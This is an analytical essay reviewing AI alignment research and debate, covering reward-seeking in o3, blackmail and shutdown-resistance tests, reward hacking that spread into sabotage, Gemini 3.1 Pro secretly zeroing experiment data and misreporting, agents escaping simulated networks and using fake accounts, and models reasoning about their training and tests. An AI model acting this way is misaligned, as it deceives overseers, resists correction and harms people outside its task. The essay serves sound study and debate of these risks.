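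The researchers also tried the method on three models, each trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, since it had started out leaning towards the grader. This is plausible, but it is a reason to put more weight on the large change during o3's training than on a small leaning at any one stage.

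Training a model to cheat also had a strong effect. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted one style choice by 33 percentage points before such training and by 86 after it. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The effect doesn't seem to be an automatic result of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a small project for a training course, and o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, but the result shows that generalising from a single company's training run is risky. The o3 versions had no safety training, so we can't infer from them how a finished product behaves.

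These findings complicate Amodei's view, but they do not show that the view he rejects is right. Reinforcement learning seems to have made o3's honesty depend on who was rewarding it, rather than simply selecting an honest persona. Yet the late version had no fixed goal that conflicted with honesty. It usually kept its promise when it believed that its grader valued honesty. Such a model is dangerous mainly when its grader is mistaken, is absent, or no longer has any power over it.

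A model can also seek reward without cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig its tests but doesn't, because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended but for the wrong reason, which makes the motive hard to train away. Moving the coin around stopped CoinRun agents from running to the end of the level, because agents with the wrong goal lost points. But a model that works out what each grader rewards doesn't lose points when developers vary the task.

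### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Variety may even help reward-seeking spread. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 10,000 rounds of practice. If they use them all on one task, a trick that works only on that task gets 10,000 rounds. If they divide them evenly among 100 tasks, each specialised trick gets 100 rounds, while a strategy that carries over completely to every task still gets 10,000.

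*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy mathematical model. In each attempt at a task, an imaginary AI either reasons about what will be rewarded or uses skills specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice, and both could eventually succeed every time. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, adding more kinds of task makes it more likely to become the AI's main approach. More kinds of task are needed for this to happen if the AI rarely reasons about reward at the start.

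Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns such reasoning into a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on real models and training pipelines. These measurements could help show whether variety favours reward-seeking outside a toy model.

Suppose an inherited motive appears in one attempt in 1,000, and each round of training raises its odds by 1 per cent because attempts that involve it earn slightly more reward. After about 700 rounds, it appears in half of all attempts. If pretraining had made it a thousand times rarer, this would take about 1,400 rounds. In this calculation, good pretraining delays a motive that training keeps rewarding but doesn't prevent it from taking over. If the motive earns no extra reward, it stays as rare as it was at the start. Developers would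 therefore need to pay attention to both the motives a model begins with and what training rewards. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines the traits a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins.

The toy models don't imply that the winning strategy will be a bad one. Keeping promises, for example, could spread across environments if graders rewarded it consistently enough. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with seeking reward. *Physics of RL* also calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeker with the same task.

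OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that reinforcing a set of beneficial traits improved its models' behaviour more broadly. Amodei would hope for this result, but a model that had become better at guessing what its graders like would also score well on many tests of good character. It could help to retrain copies of the improved model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. A model that had really acquired the traits would keep them whichever belief it held.

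## What does misbehaviour in present AI systems show?

A model that behaves well may only have worked out what its graders like, so researchers also look for motives in the cases where models behave badly. Yudkowsky and Soares give six examples in their online supplement, which Barnett and colleagues quote:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
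- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases are what we should expect if training gives an AI "alien drives", strange motives that mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use these systems every day without catching them plotting to kill everyone.

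The human reading fits blackmail and antisemitism well, since training data contains a great deal of both. It fits less well with sycophancy that appeared after an update, which the new training may simply have rewarded, without any alien or human drive behind it. When rival theories all predict a set of cases fairly well, those cases are weak evidence for one theory over another. If someone thinks the alien and human theories are equally likely, and that cases like these had a 60 per cent chance of appearing under the alien theory and 50 per cent under the human one, seeing them should raise that person's confidence in the alien theory from 50 to about 55 per cent.

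Human drives would not make a powerful AI safe either. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues thought a single superintelligent human would also pose a high risk of disaster, because that person would have preferences other people don't share.

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour, because developers kept training the models until they produced it. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss any kindness this way, including a colleague's homemade cookies. The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody repeatedly adjusted the colleague's brain to produce that kindness. But we should similarly give less weight to bad behaviour that researchers went looking for, which includes the most famous cases.

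### The blackmail tests

In Anthropic's 2025 "agentic misalignment" tests, a model worked toward a goal as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails revealing that the company planned to replace it and that an employee who stood in the way was having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic, threatened to expose the affair. Other scenarios tested whether models would leak company secrets or let someone die.

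*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) discusses the finding that some models turned to blackmail even when their replacement would have had the same goals. Omohundro and Bostrom reason that an AI protects itself because nobody else will pursue its goal, but here the replacement would have pursued it. The blackmail therefore looks less like a means to the assigned goal. It could reflect an attachment to survival for its own sake, or the models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

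Claude Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real. This is evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they recognise the scenario as fictional, but it is not conclusive, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well to satisfy the evaluator.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compare this line of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed the trainers unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

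Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** GPT-4 became famous for deceiving a worker on the site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing.
- **Missing controls.** In one study, models told to underperform on dangerous questions did so, which may show only that models follow instructions.
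- **Loose definitions.** A study of cheating at chess found that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study's definition also covered unexpected moves, and those may just be bad chess.

They note that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They compare a model in such a test to an actor playing a gangster. We learn little from a convincing performance about what the actor wants or does off stage.

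This criticism is persuasive about motives and about how often blackmail would happen in real use. It is less convincing as reassurance, because a model that is playing a part can still use real tools. If the company agent sends a real threat to a real employee, the employee is harmed even if the agent was imitating a character. Summerfield and colleagues also take the danger seriously, which is why they want better experiments.

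In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, the same choice in several forms, from a question with a one-letter answer to a simulated mailbox. Each time, the model could either do something harmful to preserve a goal or refuse and give up the goal. Adding a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse. It took harmful actions more often when it had to respond by using a software tool instead of in free text, and less often when it had to discover the facts for itself. The way a test is staged can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it would in a plainer test.

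They also had the model rank the goals by importance and the harms by severity. Adding the two rankings together explained more than half of the variation in its choices on conflicts not used in the fitting. The model was more likely to cause harm when the goal was important and less likely when the harm was severe. That is some evidence that it weighs ends against means, but an agent that cared only about its goal would have ignored the severity of the harm.

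### Shutdown and unclear instructions

A model that resists being switched off seems to confirm Omohundro's prediction about the chess robot. Palisade Research reported such resistance in 2025, most often from o3. While working through a series of maths problems, a model learned that asking for the next one would shut down its machine, and it sometimes sabotaged the shutdown so that it could finish.

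Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user had told the model to keep requesting problems and then submit all its answers, so accepting the shutdown meant failing the task. The researchers counted the model as disobedient if it did anything other than immediately request the next problem, even if it only looked around first. They ran each version 1,000 times.

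| Version of the test | Share of runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| User warns that a shutdown message may come and says to comply | 84% |
| User says that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No conflict, because the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

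When the instructions gave shutdown clear priority, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not end it. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording, it also worked less well than theirs.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests confusion about what the user wanted. In a third of the disobedient runs without a warning, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Fewer runs with a warning were disobedient, but 89 per cent of those included the same speculation. The DeepMind team concluded that the test suggests accidents caused by ambiguous instructions and gives little evidence of a drive to survive.

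One commenter objected that this misses the interesting part of the result, which is that the model worked out that being shut down would stop it finishing its task, and acted accordingly. The commenter argued that this is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, whether or not a firm instruction can override it, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the model was protecting a specific task it had been told to do, and that the experiment doesn't support the further claim that it has a general tendency to preserve itself.

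Both points are right. The experiment supports Omohundro's idea that even a trivial goal can supply a reason to avoid shutdown, but it also shows that in these models one clear sentence was enough to override that reason. It is not yet known whether that remains true of agents with longer tasks and much more reinforcement learning. Even zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million such conflicts.

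### Cheating that spreads

Blackmail and shutdown tests examine a model after training, but a study that Anthropic published in November 2025 followed a model as it learned to misbehave. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers gave the model information about reward hacking, then trained it on real coding environments from the development of Claude. It learned to score well without properly solving the tasks. When it did, its scores rose sharply on every test of misalignment, including tests for sabotaging safety research, even though nobody had trained it to do those things.

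The timing makes this better evidence than an isolated transcript, because the researchers could compare the model before and after it learned to cheat. The finding also weakens the hopeful assumption that a flaw in one reward will produce only one bad habit. If cheating on unit tests can make a model deceptive elsewhere, learning accounting tricks might make the company agent deceptive in its other work too.

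It is harder to tell from this result where the motives came from. In human writing, people who cheat at one thing often cheat at others, so training that rewards cheating may bring out a dishonest character the model had already learned from its training text. That would fit both Amodei's account of personas and the human-drives reading. But a model that had learned to pursue reward for its own sake might also lie to protect its chances of getting it. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the study provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would start the process.

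### Newer models, newer failures

Anthropic has since reported much less misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore searched for new failures in more recent models. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company, and its team plans an experiment that will remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has already objected that the experiment will take away that model's ability to withdraw consent, but its manager has overruled it.

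In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, then reported that the experiment had run successfully. It admitted what it had done only when the manager asked direct questions. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an action once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 7, but both told the team.

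Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model hides its sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11, which is compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 per cent, and a model that never did so in 20 runs could still have a rate of up to 16 per cent. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because they had refined the scenario on a few of them, especially Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its sabotage in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test made little visible difference.

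The motive in this scenario appears to be a moral objection on behalf of another AI, pursued as a disgruntled employee might pursue it, rather than survival or an arbitrary goal like paperclips. In a second scenario, GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways while working on the laptop of a fictional founder who was winding up his company. In one run, it deleted the record of a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder when he asked, but refused to rewrite the board minutes to justify the payment. In another, it turned against him and warned his investors after he had told it to stop. These runs don't reveal a single fixed goal behind GPT-5.5's behaviour.

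### Incidents outside staged scenarios

Some agents have harmed real people. Lynch and colleagues recount how a volunteer who maintains a programming library turned down an AI agent's contribution, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a batch that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those incidents "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months later. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers an earlier batch, which included an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient".

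These cases counter the objection that AI misbehaves only in staged tests. They don't show how often it misbehaves, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents completed without trouble, and the delays suggest there are incidents nobody has found yet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test builders had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to do anything similar, so four in 481 million probably understates how often models would do this when they can.

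The figure was very different in a test that gave the model a real opportunity to misbehave. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At one point it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic had switched off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards for the test, so 21 per cent isn't the rate customers would see.

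Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to poor operational security. It also names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second fault is close to what Omohundro described. People had chosen the goal, and the model treated strangers as means to it. The incidents therefore support the catastrophe argument's claims about means better than its claims about unintended final goals. An AI with an alien final goal would have had little reason to work so hard to find a piece of test data, unless it was seeking reward or trust.

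XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Either better training or a better ability to recognise tests could explain the improvement.

### Models that reason about their own training

Recognising a test is one step towards scheming. To protect its goals from training, a model also has to consider how its present actions will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, noticed this while reading transcripts of routine tests.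 Nothing in those tests mentioned training or future models.

In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. So the transcripts are evidence that it can reason in ways that protect its goals, and has some tendency to do so, but not that it has a bad motive. Højmark and Newman point out that the same reasoning could protect a misaligned goal just as well. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

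OpenAI has found similar reasoning in an internal model. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes considered the likely effect and went ahead anyway. It also generated requests to leave some of its outputs out of training.

A model's reasoning about whether it is being tested makes every other test harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers describe how a model can recognise a test of alignment but guess wrongly what the test rewards. It might try to look good by always following instructions, and so comply with a dangerous request that the testers hoped it would refuse. By the end of one training run, the reasoning had become so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

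### Low risk because of weak abilities

Despite these cases, no AI has caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from ai.rud.is, notes that the company had previously called the risk "very low". Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

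The independent evaluator METR reviewed that reasoning in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but required no redactions.

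Because capabilities are rising, it matters whether the risk is low because a model rarely tries to seize control or because its attempts would fail. Suppose one model would try in 10 per cent of its opportunities and another in 0.01 per cent. If only one attempt in a million can succeed, the risk at each opportunity is 1 in 10 million for the first model and 1 in 10 billion for the second. Years could pass without a disaster from either, and that record would be almost no evidence of which model we had. Once half of all attempts can succeed, the risk at each opportunity is 5 per cent for the first model and 0.005 per cent for the second.

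Failed attempts would tell us more, since a weak model with bad motives might try something and get caught. The absence of discovered plots, which Barnett and colleagues stress, is therefore some evidence against such motives, mostly in models that are careless as well as hostile. It does little to rule out a model that is waiting to make Bostrom's treacherous turn, and METR's doubts about monitoring weaken the evidence further.

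Jaipersaud and Creager found a small, measurable version of the same problem. They split the rate that safety tests usually report into two parts:

Harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

Qwen2.5-32B had a low rate of harmful actions in the simulated workplaces, mostly because many of its runs never reached a decision and only partly because it refused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches a decision in a tenth of its runs and chooses harm in half of those. Its harmful-action rate is 5 per cent. A successor with the same preferences that always reached a decision would have a rate of 50 per cent, and someone who saw only the 5 per cent figure could not predict that increase.

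## Can evidence from present systems settle what superintelligence would do?

Predicting how a stronger successor will behave requires forecasting both what it will be able to do and what it will try to do. Researchers have several years of measurements to support forecasts of capability, but nobody has been able to combine the separate tests of what systems try to do into a trend.

### The trend in capability

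METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A company agent at that level would finish about half of the jobs that take a human expert three and a half working days. Because the horizon measures human working time, the agent itself might need only an hour for such a job.

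A working month is about 160 hours. If the trend continues:

Months to a 160-hour horizon = 3.6 × log₂(160 / 27) ≈ 9.2

That would be late August 2027. It would also be a large improvement in reliability. If the month consists of six of the shorter jobs in a row, all of which have to succeed, a model that completes each one half the time would complete all six about once in 64 attempts. To complete the whole month half the time, it would need to complete each job about 89 per cent of the time.

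The date depends on the doubling time and the horizons themselves, and the doubling time is better established. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyses the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and finds that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast.

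| Horizon now | Doubling time | Months until 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9 |
| 12 hours (2.3 times lower) | 3.6 months | 14 |
| 62 hours (2.3 times higher) | 3.6 months | 5 |
| 27 hours | 7 months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025 | 18 |

Even a large error in the starting point moves the date by only four or five months. The doubling time could also be biased, because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

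Forecasters have had trouble predicting this trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Then Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, two and a half months after its predecessor had scored about 5. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Cotra had also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the present rate.

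The intervals were so wide because the models' abilities had nearly exceeded what the test could measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Measuring a 160-hour horizon will require another set of tasks, and each task will be expensive to time.

Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling, which is mildly reassuring for an extrapolation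 that starts at 27 hours. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warmth anywhere on the thermometer, so a model with a 160-hour horizon is not six times as capable as one with a 27-hour horizon.

The largest doubt is whether progress extends to work that a computer can't check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. METR has also started to test judgement, by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models had still improved, from "clearly below the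 bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

*Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar gap at OpenAI, where models did worse on work that employees actually gave them than on METR's original tasks. To estimate the size of the gap, the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses a general capability index to estimate METR-style time horizons at 80 per cent success, then compares them with the companies' internal figures. For matching models, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take about 18 months at METR's rate. It would take longer if performance on real work improves more slowly, as Naam finds it did at OpenAI between June and October. Some of the gap could be an artefact. For instance, if one request in five was impossible, no model could succeed on more than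 80 per cent.

So the forecast is fairly good for tasks with checkable answers and poor for the rest. This matters for the catastrophe argument because taking power from people would require both checkable tasks, such as breaking into a server, and uncheckable ones, such as judging which officials would notice and what they would do about it.

### Why there is no such trend for motives

To measure a trend across generations of models, researchers need tests with comparable results. METR can replace its tasks and keep the same unit, because an hour of human work means roughly the same thing in the old and new sets. Nobody has a unit for comparing blackmailing an employee with secretly sabotaging an experiment. The failures in Anthropic's newer scenarios differ in kind from those in its blackmail tests, so comparing them can't show whether models have become better or worse overall.

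A deeper problem is that a model can fake good character but can't fake an ability it lacks. It can fail a test of ability on purpose, but a good result, such as proving a theorem, shows that the ability exists. A good result on a test of character may show only that the model knew what the testers wanted.

Suppose that a test of the company agent finds it falsifying accounts in 40 per cent of runs, and that the rate falls to 20, 10 and then 5 per cent over the next three generations. If the trend continued, the rate would be about 0.3 per cent after four more. The rate could be falling because each generation cares more about honesty, which would be very good news, or because each is better at spotting the test, in which case the developers are losing their ability to detect the problem at the same rate. Both explanations fit the results, so the developers can't tell which is true by extending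 the trend.

### The Ponzi scheme

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *"Empiricism!" as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) makes this point with a parable about a fraud. A spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated says that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144 per cent of their money two years later. The spokesperson argues that empiricism means expecting the same again, and that anyone who doubts it must be relying on elaborate theories about Bankman's hidden motives.

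A character called the Epistemologist answers that nobody can predict future payments from past ones without a theory. "He is honest" and "he is scheming" are both claims about something unobserved, and they explain the payments equally well, since a fraudster who wants more investors will pay the early ones. To choose between them, the audience has to consider how funds work and what sort of person offers a steady 20 per cent a year.

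Suppose an honest fund always pays and a Ponzi scheme has a one-in-five chance of collapsing in any two-year period. The scheme would survive ten years with probability 0.8⁵, or about a third, so ten years of payments triple the odds that the fund is honest. An investor who knew how rare such returns are and first put the chance of honesty at 1 per cent should now put it at about 3 per cent, so the record is some evidence of honesty but the starting estimate matters far more.

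Yudkowsky then applies the lesson to AI, in a sequence that one character admits is oversimplified. The first models are too limited to consider wiping anyone out. The next ones talk openly about foolish plans to do so, until companies train them to stop. Later systems are more coherent, but training can still remove some of their goals, much as parents can discipline a seven-year-old. The models after that know what their trainers want to see and show it to them. The last models expect to win, so they act. Good behaviour in the early stages is weak evidence of how models will behave in the final one, because the reasons for it have changed.

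The parable defeats the argument that AI must be safe because it hasn't killed anyone yet, but it is less clear that anyone was making that argument. A reviewer who later returned to the parable could find nobody who had made the argument in 2024. When another reader offered Barnett and colleagues as an example, the reviewer replied that they do engage with the theory. They ask what the theory predicts and compare the prediction with what models do.

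The parable is also persuasive partly because people have seen many Ponzi schemes collapse and very few funds earn 20 per cent every year. That history is why they distrust Bankman and why the investor started at 1 per cent. There is no similar history of superintelligences from which to take a starting figure. Yudkowsky accepts that the two sides must "talk it out on the object level", where the pessimist still has to show that training tends to produce schemers.

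### Can anyone test the theory in time?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory of training supported by evidence from systems people can examine now, not for an actual hostile superintelligence. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that models with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, and then described each surprise as compatible with what they had always thought. They compare the method to theology, with its perfect beings, long chains of reasoning and a final judgement.

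One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that some arguments about AI have to be logical, because there are good reasons to think the dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce an early version of it, sceptics call it a toy. The commenter is partly right, but a logical argument needs true premises, and most of the premises here are about what training does.

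Yudkowsky's parable contains a better reply, which uses the example of a coin. One person thinks the coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads. The second theory is much easier to refute, since a single tail would do it, but that is no reason to believe it. The example is also awkward for pessimists. Ten heads in a row are compatible with a fair coin, yet they shift the odds by 1,024 to 1 in favour of the person who predicted them. A theory that spreads its probability over many outcomes becomes less likely relative to a rival each time the rival's more definite prediction comes true.

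How much the good behaviour of present systems counts against the pessimists therefore depends on what their theory predicted about weak AI. Bostrom described the treacherous turn in 2014, so it isn't an excuse invented afterwards. If a weak AI would behave well whether or not it was dangerous, a decade of good behaviour is no evidence against the prediction. The criticism by Barnett and colleagues has more force against the separate claim that training can't produce the character developers want, because that claim gave little reason to expect assistants as helpful as the present ones.

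If the optimistic and pessimistic theories both predict decent behaviour until an AI could win a conflict with humanity, then observations before that point don't favour either. In that case, the optimists' forecast that good behaviour will continue is as untested as the pessimists' forecast that it will stop.

The two sides disagree about some features of today's systems, such as whether their misbehaviour looks alien or human. The reviewer of the parable thought pessimists should question whether alien drives would look inhuman, rather than lecture about hidden variables. An alien that wanted to persuade or threaten people would do it in human language. Some behaviour is also strange by human standards, such as models' reactions to specially constructed nonsense text. The parable's stages are also a prediction about moderately capable systems. The signs of reward-seeking in o3 and of reasoning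 about training in GLM-5.3 partly fit the fourth stage, although GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals, which the parable gives no reason to expect.

#### Whether a deep theory owes us predictions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had put a similar challenge to Yudkowsky in written discussions that MIRI published in 2021. Yudkowsky holds that a few deep principles govern anything that plans effectively, and that people who hope for a powerful planner without dangerous tendencies haven't understood them. Ngo asked what these principles had predicted in advance, since deep theories in science usually earn trust through successful predictions. Yudkowsky compared the situation to rejecting a design for a perpetual motion machine, which a physicist can do without finding the faulty wheel because conservation of energy rules out all such machines.

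The comparison shows well what a deep theory can do, but it supports Ngo more than Yudkowsky. Physicists can justifiably dismiss a perpetual motion machine without examining it because earlier researchers had measured energy in engines, chemical reactions and falling weights, and found it conserved each time. The nearest equivalents for goal-directed AI are the coherence theorems, which allow for agents that avoid exploitation without maximising anything, and the experiments on consistency, which gave mixed results. These don't yet justify rejecting a proposal for safe AI without examining it.

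### When thought experiments beat trends

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, took a position between these two in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). He argues that a large enough change in quantity often produces a change in kind. Uranium, for example, starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. Language models had already acquired abilities that smaller versions showed little sign of, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Someone who only extends present trends will miss changes like these.

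He therefore recommends thought experiments about ideal optimisers as a guide alongside current systems and the example of humans. He thinks most machine learning researchers give such reasoning too little weight, and that the people who favour it underrate empirical findings, which have often held up surprisingly well in much larger systems.

A thought experiment deserves more trust than a trend when it gives a reason for the trend to break. The treacherous turn does this by describing a system that behaves well only while it is weak. But the thought experiment can't provide numbers, such as the share of trained systems that would behave this way.

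Uranium also shows how theory and measurement can work together. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. They counted neutrons as the pile grew, and worked out in advance which layer would set off a self-sustaining reaction. Temperature readings would not have helped them predict this. They knew from theory which quantity to measure, and it changed smoothly all the way to the threshold. AI researchers would like an equivalent for motives, something they could measure in weak models to reliably forecast what strong ones will do. Reward-seeking is a candidate, but nobody has shown that it leads to a bid for power.

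### Is there only one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares think experience with weaker systems can't settle what a superintelligence would do. Barnett and colleagues quote them as saying that the central difficulty is "the gap between before and after". Before the gap, an AI can't kill everyone or resist correction, so developers can test ideas and repair mistakes. After it, an AI that tried to do either would succeed, so every safeguard has to work the first time it is used on such a system.

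Barnett and colleagues reply that the line is not sharp. Microsoft, for example, could not easily be shut down, but it could not take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people will be able to observe problems and correct them. They compare this to genetic engineering that made people smarter over many generations. Humanity would have more than one try, even though the last generation could defeat everyone else. They also argue that language models have become far easier to control since GPT-1 because companies released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

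Some of this criticism doesn't address the "one try" argument, which holds however fast AI progresses. Slower progress gives people more observations from before the gap, but none of a system that could win and knows it. In their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people enslaving dragons that will roast their masters once grown, however slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. Microsoft is also a slightly odd comparison, because thousands of the people who run it would refuse to help it attack humanity.

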